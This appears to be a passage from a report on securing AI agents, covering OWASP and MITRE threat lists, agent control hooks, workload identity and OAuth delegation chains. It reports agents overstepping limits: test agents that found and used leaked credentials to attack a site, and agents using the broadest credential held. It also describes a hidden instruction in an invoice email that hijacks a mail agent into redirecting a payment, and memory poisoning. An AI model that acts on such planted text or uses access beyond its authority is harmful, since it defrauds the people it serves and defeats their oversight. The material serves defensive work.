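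### What supports the ranking

The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), credits hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments on an early public draft. Advice came from a review board of specialists, including Apostol Vassilev of NIST and staff from the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Zenity, which sells security for agents.

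This is broad expert review, but it's weak evidence for the order of the entries. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) describes the list as "built from real incidents, not theory", but Sotiropoulos and colleagues name incidents for only six entries, and none for identity abuse, insecure messages, cascades or human trust. At least four of the six (EchoLeak, Auto-GPT and attacks on GitHub's MCP server and Gemini's memory) were demonstrations by security researchers. Demonstrating that an attack is possible is enough to justify listing it, but doesn't show that it is more common or more damaging than the one ranked below it. The launch post gives no method for the ranking.

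No single order of threats suits every system either. For an assistant contained in a vendor's product, Sotiropoulos picks goal hijack, memory poisoning and human trust. For networks of agents that belong to different organisations, he picks five others and leaves out goal hijack, the first entry in the published list.

In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its older list, for applications built on language models, with a ranking based partly on recorded incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), this list covers models used as components of an application, while the agent list covers models that use tools and memory and take actions with downstream effects. The two lists are meant to be used together. ReversingLabs reported that OWASP's team collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers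 to identify the 6,639 with enough detail to sort. A vote by practitioners counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

The practitioner vote and the incident record differed most usefully on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, and it stayed there, although incident counts alone would have left it out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the counts can't confirm it, because they would also be low if companies failed to notice injections, or if they reported the resulting leak but never found the hidden text that caused it. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident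 record, and it rose from ninth to seventh place.

Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, moved from sixth place to third. The results from the vote and the incidents were largely consistent for this threat. However, the figures don't show how often failures occur, because nobody knows how many applications were running or how many failures went unreported. A company therefore can't use them to calculate the chance that its own payment agent will fail.

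### Attack stages and system layers

MITRE ATLAS sorts attacks on AI systems into tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data, and techniques for achieving them. In 2025 MITRE added techniques specific to agents, including poisoning an agent's context and stealing data through its tool calls. Organising attacks by stage suits testers planning an attack and investigators reconstructing one. In the invoice case, it would lead them to treat the delivery of the email, the change in the mail agent's behaviour and the transfer as separate stages at which the company might have caught the fraud. An OWASP entry such as goal hijack covers much of that sequence under one name.

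MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, is a method for identifying threats to a particular system. It divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model, through data, agent software and infrastructure, to the ecosystem where agents interact. An analyst lists the threats in each layer, then looks for threats that cross layers, such as the fraudster's line, which enters as data and ends as a payment. This can reveal threats that no top-ten list includes, but it takes more work and requires knowing what is in each layer. The company in the invoice example knows little about the layers inside the payment firm's tool.

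The approaches combine easily. In *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It*, Stevens (2026) checked the design of one operations agent on Google Cloud against both OWASP and ATLAS. The first control he added was a policy check that refuses every tool call the rules don't expressly allow.

Links between the documents are still incomplete. In January 2026 Sotiropoulos listed mappings from the agent list to ATLAS and to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework as future work. An appendix to the 2026 language-model list maps its ten risks to nine frameworks, including ATLAS, OWASP's agent list and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but not SP 800-53. In September OWASP (2026) announced a crosswalk from its guidance to established security and compliance frameworks.

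### Mapping the hidden line in the invoice

The table follows the 840 euros from the email to the fraudster's account. The mapping is again an illustration, not NIST text.

| Step | OWASP entry | Closest SP 800-53 control | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mail agent reads the hidden line and adopts the new account | ASI01, goal hijack | SI-10(6), injection prevention | Poorly, because the usual methods need a strict separation of data from commands |
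| The orchestrator passes the account number on | ASI08, cascading failures | AC-4, information flow enforcement | Partly, if software outside the model tracks where the number came from |
| The payment agent uses the company's credential | ASI03, identity and privilege abuse | AC-6, least privilege | Well, if the authority covers one invoice and one account |
| The tool sends the money | ASI02, tool misuse | AC-3, access enforcement | Well, if the tool checks the account against the supplier record |

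Insecure communication (ASI07) is missing because nobody forged or altered a message. Encrypting and signing the messages would not have stopped the wrong account number from getting through. Human trust (ASI09) would apply if a manager had to approve the payment. Berenstein describes a nearly identical case in which a finance assistant reads a poisoned invoice and recommends an "urgent" payment, which the manager approves.

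No existing control fits the first step well. SI-10 requires an organisation to check that inputs are valid, and the fraudster's sentence would pass. Its enhancement SI-10(6) is closer because it requires the organisation to prevent injections of untrusted data. NIST's discussion of it offers two methods, an interface that keeps data separate from code and special characters that mark text as data, but both depend on a strict separation between data and code that language models lack. An assessor could still record SI-10(6) as satisfied because the company filters its email, and the mapping would then show a safeguard where the company has least protection.

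The practical answer is to rely on the later steps. In its 2026 language-model list, as quoted by Invicti, OWASP advises readers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. That works for payments, which the tool can check against a record. It works less well where the harm is in the text itself. For example, if the hidden line makes the mail agent leave a supplier's complaint out of a summary for the manager, there is no later tool call at which the company could stop the harm.

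### The Agent Control Standard

A control that fits a threat still needs a place to run. Microsoft notes that general-purpose policy engines, programs that apply written rules to a request, give consistent answers but contain no model of an agent's loop. They don't determine when the agent's software should consult them or what information it should send.

The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is an attempt to settle this for all agent platforms. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* page, it defines how platforms expose "middleware hooks" and how safety policies can be enforced through them. A hook is a point at which the platform pauses the agent and calls other software. Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, explains that before a tool call runs, the platform sends the tool's name and arguments, the agent's identity and the earlier turns to a separate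 "Guardian Agent". The guardian can permit, deny, modify, ask about or defer the action. Two other parts of ACS cover logs of each decision and a live inventory of the agent's models, tools and memory stores.

In the invoice example, a hook on the payment tool could serve as the company's own gateway for checking the account. ACS might also help with the second step in the table. A May 2026 draft in the Agent Control Standard repository includes an optional profile that records each piece of data's origin and what it derives from. A guardian could then refuse any payment to an account number that came from an email. However, the mail agent's whole answer derives from that email, so a strict rule would reject the 840-euro amount too. The company would then need a purchase order or other record to confirm the amount.

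ACS is at an early stage. Its developers released version 0.1.0 under an open-source licence on 27 May 2026 and had donated it to OWASP by September. OWASP's page gives no version number or maturity level. An undated copy of the Agent Control Standard repository labels version 0.1 a public preview, and its roadmap doesn't extend MCP and A2A to support "deny" and "modify" until version 3. According to the project's launch announcement, no single company controls the specification, but two of the coordinators it names are Zenity employees, and Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, also sells agent controls. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials, so a buyer would need to ask which one a supplier means when it claims to "support ACS".

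### Testing a mapped control

Suppose the mail agent saves the fraudster's account number for next month's invoice. The attack is now also memory poisoning (ASI06). OWASP has a reference defence for this called Agent Memory Guard, which checks everything the agent writes to or reads from its memory and can block or quarantine suspicious entries. A company could map ASI06 to Agent Memory Guard and mark the risk as covered.

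Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) reports that the tool caught 37 of 40 attacks and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless samples. With so few harmless samples, that result is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 18%. Two of the missed attacks were access keys slightly longer than the pattern the detector expected. The benchmark did not include attackers who had adapted to the published rules, but the developers plan to test this. The tool's detectors look for signs such as injection phrases, leaked secrets and changes to protected entries, so they may miss a plain note that a supplier has a new bank account.

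## Giving an agent its own identity

Most of the controls in the invoice example work only if the payment tool can identify the program calling it. A rule that the mail agent may not change supplier records cannot be enforced if the mail agent and the payment agent log in under the same name. Companies have managed identities for employees and servers for decades, so much of what an agent needs already exists, but many companies skip it because letting the agent use someone's existing credential is quicker.

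### What a borrowed credential hides

Suppose four clerks and the payment agent share one login at the payment firm. The firm's log can't show which of them sent the 840 euros to the fraudster, and the company can't cut off the agent without locking out the clerks. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Who's Minding the Agent* describes nearly the same case, in which an agent follows a hidden instruction and starts making fraudulent payments under a shared service account.

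A static API key, a long random string that a program sends with each request, proves only that the sender has a copy. NIST warned in its August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* that such keys give broad access to a service and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Agents can find them there. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found working credentials for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and used them in an attack on the site, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

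An agent on an employee's laptop usually runs under her account. The operating system gives a program the rights of the person who started it, so the agent can open whatever she can, and the log records its actions under her name. *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a FedScoop commentary, points out that such a log can't show whether she took the action, the agent took it on her behalf, or the agent found an unexpected route to its goal. If she denies making a payment, the company has no evidence either way.

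In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, proposed that every agent should have its own identity. When an agent works for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, so that the agent can do only what both it and the person are allowed to do. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles."

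### From registration to retirement

The usual alternative is workload identity, a verifiable identity that belongs to a running piece of software instead of a person. The company first registers the payment agent, recording its name, its purpose, the model and tools it uses, and the person responsible for it. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, a TechRadar article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, recommends recording the owner, access and model of every agent in use.

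SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) can carry that record to other systems. Companies already use it to open a new employee's accounts and close them when the employee leaves. Here, the company's directory would ask the payment firm to create an account for the payment agent. SCIM's core standard defines records for users and groups, so the two firms would have to agree on extra fields for the agent's owner and model.

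Next, the company needs evidence that the program requesting the payment agent's identity is the payment agent. A password would only move the problem, because somebody would have to store it where the program could read it. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard, instead uses attestation, which means checking evidence about the software and its host. SPIRE, a program that implements SPIFFE, first checks the machine, for instance through a signed statement from the cloud provider that runs it. A SPIRE component on that machine then queries the operating system for details about the process requesting an identity, such as which account it runs under and which packaged copy of the software it came from. If these details match the registration, SPIRE issues a credential.

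That credential is often an X.509 certificate, the kind websites use to prove their addresses. It contains the payment agent's name, a public key, an expiry time and the signature of the company's issuing server. When the agent connects to the company's gateway, it signs part of the opening exchange with the matching private key, which stays on the host. The gateway checks that signature against the certificate, so a thief who copies only the certificate can't impersonate the agent. SPIRE's certificates last an hour by default, and SPIRE replaces them automatically before they expire.

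A certificate used this way protects one connection. If the payment firm has a load balancer (a machine that distributes incoming requests) in front of its tool, the agent's connection may end there, in which case the tool receives the load balancer's identity instead of the agent's. The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) is writing specifications for such cases. In its drafts, the agent can attach to its request a token containing its name and public key, along with a signed proof that it holds the private key. Both can pass through the load balancer to the tool. NIST still described WIMSE as an emerging standard in August 2026.

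The payment firm may also require an access token, a string that grants specific permissions. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, much like cash. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an IETF standard from 2023, ties the token to a key:

1. The payment agent proves that it holds a private key when it asks for the token, and the issuing server puts a fingerprint of the matching public key in the token.
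2. With every request, the payment agent sends a short signed statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
3. The payment tool checks the signature and the fingerprint, and can refuse an identifier it has already seen.

A stolen token is then useless without the private key. But the signed statement doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the amount and the account number.

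When the company retires the payment agent, it deletes the registration so that SPIRE stops issuing certificates, and it uses SCIM to close the account at the payment firm. The last certificate expires within the hour. If the company forgets to do this, it leaves an orphaned identity that somebody else could exploit, a risk identified by the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group. The company may also have to retire the agent quickly. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that isolating one machine may not stop a compromised agent that can reach several services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The workshop report lists credential revocation among the areas needing more work.

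### Where good credentials stop helping

None of this would have prevented the invoice fraud, because the payment agent would have proved its identity and still sent the money to the wrong account. But the company would have had an accurate record of which agent paid, and could have shut off that agent alone.

Some older services accept only static keys. For these, Thakker recommends a proxy that adds the key to the agent's outgoing requests, so that the agent never holds it. However, a proxy that adds the key to any request becomes a confused deputy itself. If several agents share one key behind the proxy, nobody can tell from the service's log which agent made a request. Keeping the key in a vault on the agent's own machine moves the secret without protecting it.

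Attackers can also target the servers that issue tokens, since anyone who steals a signing key can forge tokens for any agent those servers cover. NIST IR 8587, which ExecutiveGov describes as a joint report with CISA, advises on protecting tokens from forgery, theft and misuse. NIST still called it a draft in August 2026. The commentary in FedScoop mentions September guidance from NIST for federal agencies and cloud providers on verifying tokens and managing their life cycle. That guidance is probably the final version of IR 8587.

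### The NCCoE project

The NCCoE, the NIST centre behind the design tenets for agent identity, wants to demonstrate how these parts work together. It builds example systems from commercial products and publishes the instructions. In February 2026, the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for comments on a possible demonstration. It suggested three uses: office assistants, security analysis and software development. Its list of candidate standards included SPIFFE, SCIM and OAuth, the main standard for granting software limited access.

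The paper limited the project to agents inside an enterprise, where the operator has more control and visibility. It excluded language models working alone, systems that only retrieve documents for a model, and external agents from untrusted sources. It left public-facing and individual agents for possible later work. This scope covers the mail agent and the payment agent but not a supplier's billing agent.

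Comments were due by 2 April. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) counts more than 600 formal responses. He leads NIST's digital identity programme and told a conference run by the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, that most of the roughly 650 emails had dozens of pages of attachments. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, he says that standards are usually much more mature when the NCCoE starts this kind of work. More respondents wanted to develop existing standards than to replace them.

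In the August post, NIST drew on these comments to criticise five habits: sharing credentials, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under local user accounts, and asking people for so many approvals that they stop reading them. It argued that these are old identity problems that agents' speed and scale make worse. NIST then published a summary of the comments on a resource hub. The NCCoE invites further comments on a rolling basis through its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In September, it outlined a demonstration for software development.

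*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October and set out the ten tenets. According to Biometric Update's summary, they treat every agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. An agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. The tenets also call for separating an agent's permissions from its decisions and keeping a tamper-evident record of its actions.

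Organisations need to combine the tenets. To stop a confused deputy, for example, NIST calls for delegation, least privilege, separation of policy from the agent, and deterministic access decisions, so that the same request always gets the same result. In the invoice case, the gateway would use identity to establish that the payment agent is calling, and delegation to establish whom it is acting for. The gateway would still need a narrow permission and a fixed rule to reject the fraudster's account.

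NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The August post gives a good idea of where the work is incomplete:

| What the tenets call for | What companies can use now | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| An identity separate from any person's | SPIFFE and X.509, for agents the company runs | An established equivalent for consumers' agents |
| A link to whoever launched the agent | OAuth | A finished standard for carrying the link, with shrinking authority, through several agents |
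| Minimal, temporary access | Short-lived tokens, with DPoP to limit theft | Routine use of narrow permissions, which many companies have not achieved even for staff |
| People involved when the stakes rise | Approval prompts | A standard for when and how to ask |

Even the available parts are unevenly deployed. In comments on NIST's January request, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) warned that the identity infrastructure organisations have installed does not match the fine-grained results that users and agents need from it. The NCCoE's final product will be a practice guide in NIST's SP 1800 series, based on demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings. In November, NIST still described the demonstration as planned.

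### How far SP 800-63-4 applies

The NCCoE also plans to apply SP 800-63-4, the federal digital identity guidelines that NIST completed in 2025. They cover checking who someone is, logging them in, and passing the result to another organisation. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) reports that companies and groups that answered NIST's January request agreed that the guidelines are the foundation for agents but are incomplete.

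The guidelines work well for the people who deal with the payment agent. The company can use them to decide how strictly to check the administrator who registers the agent or the employee who asks it to make a payment. The guidelines' advice on cryptographic keys and on protecting login assertions is also useful for software.

The guidelines fit the agent itself much less well. An agent has no passport or face to check, so the nearest equivalent to proving its identity is attestation plus a named owner. Logging in is a harder case because the highest assurance level requires a person to respond explicitly to each login request, for instance by touching a security key. This makes it harder for malware on the computer to use the key unnoticed. The payment agent has to sign requests with nobody present, so it can't meet that requirement in the intended sense, and once a hidden instruction has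 taken it over, it resembles the malware the requirement is meant to stop. An agency therefore shouldn't give an agent one of these assurance levels just because its key is strong.

Kantara had intended to extend its risk framework for human identity to agents, but decided that agents needed a separate one. Agents can exist for seconds, have no fixed location, and can be copied in large numbers. These traits are a stronger argument against reusing rules for people than against reusing workload identity, because the workload identity standard SPIFFE was already built for short-lived software that runs in many copies.

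### What counts as the same agent

If the payment agent's model runs on a supplier's servers, the company could replace it with a cheaper one while barely changing the agent's own software, and SPIRE may keep issuing the same identity. New instructions or a new tool could alter the agent's behaviour just as much without changing anything SPIRE checks. Kantara uses the term "identity drift" for an agent whose capabilities change while its trust and authorisation levels stay the same.

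The company could issue a new identity after every change, but it would then have to rewrite each access rule that names the agent, and the agent's history would be split across many identities, making it harder to audit. It is more practical to keep the same identity, record the versions of the model, instructions and tools, and suspend the agent's permissions after any change until its owner has reviewed it. This still depends on the model supplier announcing updates, because attestation of the agent's host doesn't show what is running on the supplier's servers.

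A related choice is whether an identity belongs to the agent or to a single run. Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task. At the end of the month, the company might run 20 copies of the payment agent at once. If all 20 share one identity, an investigator can't tell which copy received the fraudster's account number. But nobody can easily review a year of the agent's payments if each run has an unrelated identity. The company can avoid both problems by giving the agent a stable name for access rules and adding a run number to each credential and log entry.

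There is no agreed standard for describing an agent's versions and runs, so companies that do this have to invent their own format. An Internet-Draft by Kasselman and colleagues addresses authentication and authorisation for AI agents, but it is an individual draft and not an IETF standard, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* notes.

### Agents on personal devices and from outside

Attestation works best on servers that a company manages. On a laptop, the operating system may not distinguish an agent written in Python from dozens of harmless scripts, because they all run as the same Python program under the employee's account. Her other programs may also be able to read any key in her files. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, or inside hardened software that restricts them from the start. A container also gives SPIRE something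 more specific to check, but the employee loses some of the convenience of running the agent locally.

Consumer agents are harder still because the businesses they deal with have almost no control over them. If a shopper gives an agent her password, the shop may see an ordinary customer logging in. NIST argues that secure methods will also have to be easy to use, or people will keep sharing credentials. Galluzzo says that the NCCoE has decided to cover consumer uses too, which widens the scope it set in February.

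The FIDO Alliance is looking at ways to issue authenticators to agents and bind them to their users' identities, but NIST described this work as in its early phases. FIDO is best known for passkeys, which replace passwords with a private key that a person usually unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Dominic Forrest of iProov, a biometrics company, pointed out at FIDO's conference that an agent may be able to show a valid passkey login when nobody has verified the user's specific intent. For example, a shopper who logs in to buy shoes has not necessarily agreed to buy a pair that costs 300 euros.

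The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored, Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* proposes tying an agent to a personhood credential, which proves that a real person is behind it, and giving that person a different pseudonym at each service. This could protect privacy better than using the same name everywhere, but it would require someone to issue personhood credentials widely and services to accept them.

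A company that deals with another company's agents has to decide which credentials to trust. SPIFFE lets two organisations exchange public keys so that each can verify the other's certificates, but they have to arrange this beforehand. A supplier's billing agent could then prove that it belongs to the supplier, but its certificate would not show that the supplier guards its keys or that the bill is correct. In a comment on NIST's August post, the identity company Hushmesh argued that anyone who accepts an outside agent also depends on the infrastructure, staff and key management of the organisation that runs it. These dependencies accumulate when agents from several firms work together. Hushmesh concludes that agents need a new architecture, which it is developing.

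GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, has proposed a naming service for parties with no prior arrangement. It ties each agent to a domain, so a company could check that a billing agent comes from its supplier's domain. But a fraudster could register a domain one letter away from the supplier's, and an agent from that domain would pass the same technical check.

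## Passing authority from a person to an agent and onward

A payment agent that can prove its identity still needs authority to spend the company's money. That authority starts with the employee, who passes it to the orchestrator, which passes part of it to the payment agent. OAuth was designed for a shorter path, from one person to one application, such as a calendar program that needs access to the person's email. The IETF extended OAuth in 2020 so that one program could pass authority to another, and several drafts now propose ways to adapt that extension to agents.

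### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two main ways a program can act for a person. In impersonation, the program receives some of the person's rights, and the service it contacts can't tell the two apart. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the service can see that it is acting for the person.

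An impersonating program may still have narrow authority, since whoever issues its token can limit the token's permissions, lifetime or even number of uses. But as with a borrowed login, the payment firm can't tell that an agent is involved, so its log doesn't record one and it can't apply a lower limit to agents.

Some agents already impersonate people in a cruder way, by logging in as them. The OpenID Foundation group that answered NIST's request for information reported that private equity firms had let assistants log in to email and document stores as partners of the firm, to research acquisitions. It also reported that insurers' agents were deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters. These reports come from the group's members, who named no firms and gave no numbers. The March 2026 response builds on the Foundation's October 2025 white paper on agent identity. The group thought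 NIST could help most by stating clearly that users and agents must not share credentials.

### From access token to token exchange

In ordinary OAuth, an application must send the employee to an authorization server before it can act for her. She logs in and agrees to the permissions the application has requested. The server then issues an access token, which the application attaches to each request it makes for her.

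Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, short signed documents made up of fields called claims. The subject claim (`sub`) names the person, and the audience claim (`aud`) names the service that should accept the token. The scope lists the permissions, and the expiry (`exp`) sets the time after which the service must refuse the token. A service can check the signature with the issuer's public key, without contacting the issuer. This makes the check fast, but the service may keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires.

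Token exchange lets a program trade a token it has received for one that suits the next service. When the orchestrator hands the payment to the payment agent, the exchange works as follows:

1. The payment agent logs in to the company's authorization server under its own identity. It sends a subject token, which represents the employee, and an actor token, which represents the agent. It also names the service it wants to call and the permissions it wants.
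2. The server validates both tokens. The subject token may contain a `may_act` claim that names who is allowed to act for the employee, and the server can use it to decide whether this agent qualifies.
3. The server applies the company's policy and issues a new token, with the employee in the `sub` claim and the payment agent in an actor claim, `act`.

Much of this is optional. Without an actor token, the server can't issue a delegation token, and even with one it may leave out the agent's name. A supplier can therefore "support token exchange" without identifying its agents to the services they call. A company can even skip the agent's own login in the first step, but then anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

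Scopes are another weak point because a scope is only a word, such as "payments", and each service defines what it means. If an agent requests several scopes for several services in one token, it requests every scope at every service. For example, an agent that needs to read the mailbox and write to the payment tool would also request permission to write to the mailbox.

Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), an IETF standard from 2023, add a claim called `authorization_details`. NIST said in its August post that concern over fixed, coarse scopes prompted the standard. The claim contains structured entries, each with a type and the fields that type needs. A payment firm could define a type with fields for the invoice number, amount, currency and account. The authorization server and the payment tool both have to understand the type, so a company can't use such entries with a payment firm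 that only recognises the word "payments".

### Attenuation in the invoice payment

Attenuation is the rule that authority may shrink but never grow as it passes along a chain. To state it exactly, let Aₙ be the set of actions allowed after n handoffs. Let P be the actions that the next agent's own policy allows, and T the actions that its task requires. Then:

Aₙ₊₁ ⊆ Aₙ ∩ Pₙ₊₁ ∩ Tₙ₊₁

The next agent may do only what appears in all three sets, and the server may restrict it further. Where the sets differ only in a spending limit, the lowest limit applies.

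Suppose the employee may pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros, and the company caps every agent at 1,000. She asks the orchestrator to pay a supplier's latest invoice without stating the amount. The orchestrator therefore starts with authority for one invoice from that supplier, up to 1,000 euros. It hands the job to the payment agent with the same limit. The company's software then looks up the invoice, number 2291 for 840 euros, and the server limits the token for the payment tool to that invoice. The three tokens would contain the following:

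| Claim | Token 1: employee to orchestrator | Token 2: orchestrator to payment agent | Token 3: payment agent to payment tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` | Employee | Employee | Employee |
| `act` | None | Orchestrator | Payment agent, with the orchestrator nested inside |
| `aud` | Orchestrator | Payment agent | Payment tool |
| `authorization_details` | One invoice from this supplier, up to 1,000 euros | One invoice from this supplier, up to 1,000 euros | Invoice 2291, 840 euros, to the account in the supplier record |

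If the invoice were for 1,200 euros, the employee could pay it but the agent could not, so the orchestrator would have to return the job to her. If her own limit were 500 euros, the agent's higher cap would not let her exceed it. The payment agent receives token 2, which allows up to 1,000 euros, but the payment tool should reject that token because its audience claim names the payment agent.

RFC 8693 does not require attenuation. It mentions a narrower token as something a server might issue, and it leaves the trust model to each deployment. The company has to write that requirement into its authorization server, which needs a reliable source for the task's limits. If the server accepts whatever limits the payment agent requests, a hijacked agent will request the full 1,000 euros.

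A token can also be narrower than the one it derives from and still permit the wrong payment. Suppose the orchestrator takes the account number from the mail agent and requests a token that allows one payment of 840 euros to the fraudster's account. If token 2 allowed payment to any account, this request would satisfy the attenuation rule, because one account is a subset of all accounts. The example is safe only because the server takes the account from the supplier record.

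The formula also doesn't limit how many times an action can be repeated. An agent allowed to pay invoice 2291 would still be allowed to pay it again a minute later. To prevent a second payment, the company needs a single-use token or a payment tool that checks whether the invoice has already been paid.

Finally, attenuation applies to one chain at a time, but an agent may belong to many. If the payment agent works for 20 employees, it may hold 20 tokens, each properly limited. The OpenID Foundation group warns of agents that use the most powerful credential available for actions beyond what the user intended. For example, the payment agent could use the finance director's token for a clerk's request, and the payment tool would receive a valid token. The company can reduce this risk by giving each run of the agent only the token for its own task.

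### Drafts for longer chains

Token exchange defines a single swap of one token for another and leaves much of the surrounding design open. The newer drafts fill in those gaps for particular situations, beginning with a chain of services inside one company.

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) deals with attackers who are already inside the company's network. From one compromised service, an attacker might call others without a real request, pose as a user or alter an amount. As a defence, the service that first receives the employee's request exchanges her access token for a transaction token, which lasts minutes or less. This token records who made the request and the details that should not change during the job, such as the invoice number and the amount. Each later service verifies the token's signature and decides for itself whether to allow the request.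 If a compromised service changed the amount from 840 euros to 8,400, the request would no longer match the token.

In the basic flow, every internal service receives the same transaction token. The company sets the authority when a request enters its systems and does not reduce it at each step. NIST hopes that Transaction Tokens will help authority shrink as agents pass it on, but in this flow any reduction depends on how narrowly the company defines the transaction at the start. The draft also covers jobs that begin inside the company. A service that makes the overnight payments can request a token in the name of an employee it picks from its own data. The token service has to approve the request, but the employee does not have to be present to confirm it.

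Transaction tokens work within one trust domain, a group of systems under common security controls, and the payment firm's tool is outside it. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes a method for obtaining access across domains when a company's staff already log in to the other firm's service through the company's identity provider. The orchestrator's software sends proof of the employee's login to the identity provider, which checks company policy and returns a signed grant addressed to the payment firm's authorization server. That server applies its own policy and issues an access token for the payment tool.

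The employee doesn't have to approve the connection at the payment firm. In ordinary OAuth she would, and the company's identity provider would not see that the two applications had been connected. The draft instead gives the company control over which applications can reach which services. For business payments this seems right, because the money belongs to the company. It is less clearly right for consumers, because a consumer's identity provider may be less committed to her interests than a company is to its own. The draft's wording became less specific to enterprises in version 03, after feedback from implementers.

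The grant is one application of a more general draft, *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Schwenkschuster and colleagues, 2026), under which the same protocol runs each time a request crosses into another trust domain. The IETF invited final comments on the general draft until 11 May 2026.

Other proposals address agents explicitly. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications offer no consistent way to represent an actor across token types or to indicate what kind of entity the actor is. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026) adds one field for the agent that acts and another for the person or system that set it to work. Another version of the proposal uses the ordinary subject field to name an agent that works alone, so the format is evidently not settled. Much of the broader agent draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026)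 refers to existing OAuth work.

The table shows the stage each main document has reached. "Proposed Standard" is the first formal level of IETF standard, and many widely used protocols never go beyond it. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) gives final approval.

| Document | What it adds | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange (RFC 8693) | Trading one token for another, with subject and actor claims | Proposed Standard since January 2020 |
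| Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) | Structured limits such as an amount and an account | Proposed Standard since May 2023 |
| Identity and Authorization Chaining | A general method for crossing trust domains | Version 14 dates from June 2026, after the final call for comments |
| Transaction Tokens | One signed record for a whole transaction | Working group consensus on version 11 (July 2026), with submission to the IESG planned for December |
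| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Access to another firm's service through the company's login system | Working group draft, whose version 04 (May 2026) had an expiry date of 22 November |
| OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation | A consistent way to name actors | Individual draft from April 2026, with an expiry date of 1 November |
| Transaction Tokens For Agents | Fields for the agent and whoever started it | Individual draft from April 2026 |

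At a June 2026 meeting of the IETF's OAuth working group, George Fletcher, an editor of Transaction Tokens, said that 32 drafts on agents and delegation had appeared in six months. He had used Claude to find and evaluate them, so the count is approximate. He asked how the group should decide which drafts to adopt, since there were too many for one person to read. A company choosing a product today can't know which of these formats will survive, so the safest option is to rely on the two finished standards where they are sufficient.

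### How long access outlasts its withdrawal

Suppose each token in the invoice example lasts five minutes, and the company withdraws the employee's authority at 10:00, just after the server has issued token 1. If each new token gets a full five minutes, the orchestrator can exchange token 1 for token 2 just before 10:05, and the payment agent can exchange token 2 for token 3 just before 10:10. Token 3 then works until almost 10:15. If each new token instead inherits the expiry time of the one before it, all three stop working at 10:05.

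In general, a chain of n tokens that each last L minutes can keep access alive for up to nL minutes with fresh lifetimes, but only L minutes with inherited expiry. This calculation assumes that:

- services check only a token's signature, contents and expiry, without asking the issuer whether it is still valid
- the authorization server doesn't check the employee's current status during an exchange
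- nobody sends the later services a notice of the withdrawal
- each exchange happens at the last possible moment, and all clocks agree
- no agent has a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens without the employee.

Jones and colleagues treat a token exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. The old token's expiry may influence the new one's, and a deployment may pass on news of a revocation, but neither is a general property of the protocol. In their worked examples, new tokens last either one minute or one hour. If each exchange starts a new lifetime, three successive one-hour tokens could extend access to almost three hours.

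Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid the token service to accept an expired token, but allow a transaction token to outlive the token the requester presented. They advise the service to assess whether the transaction token's short lifetime and link to one transaction make this safe. In their basic flow, all the services use the same transaction token, so if the access token and the transaction token each last five minutes, the authority lasts at most about ten minutes, however many services take part.

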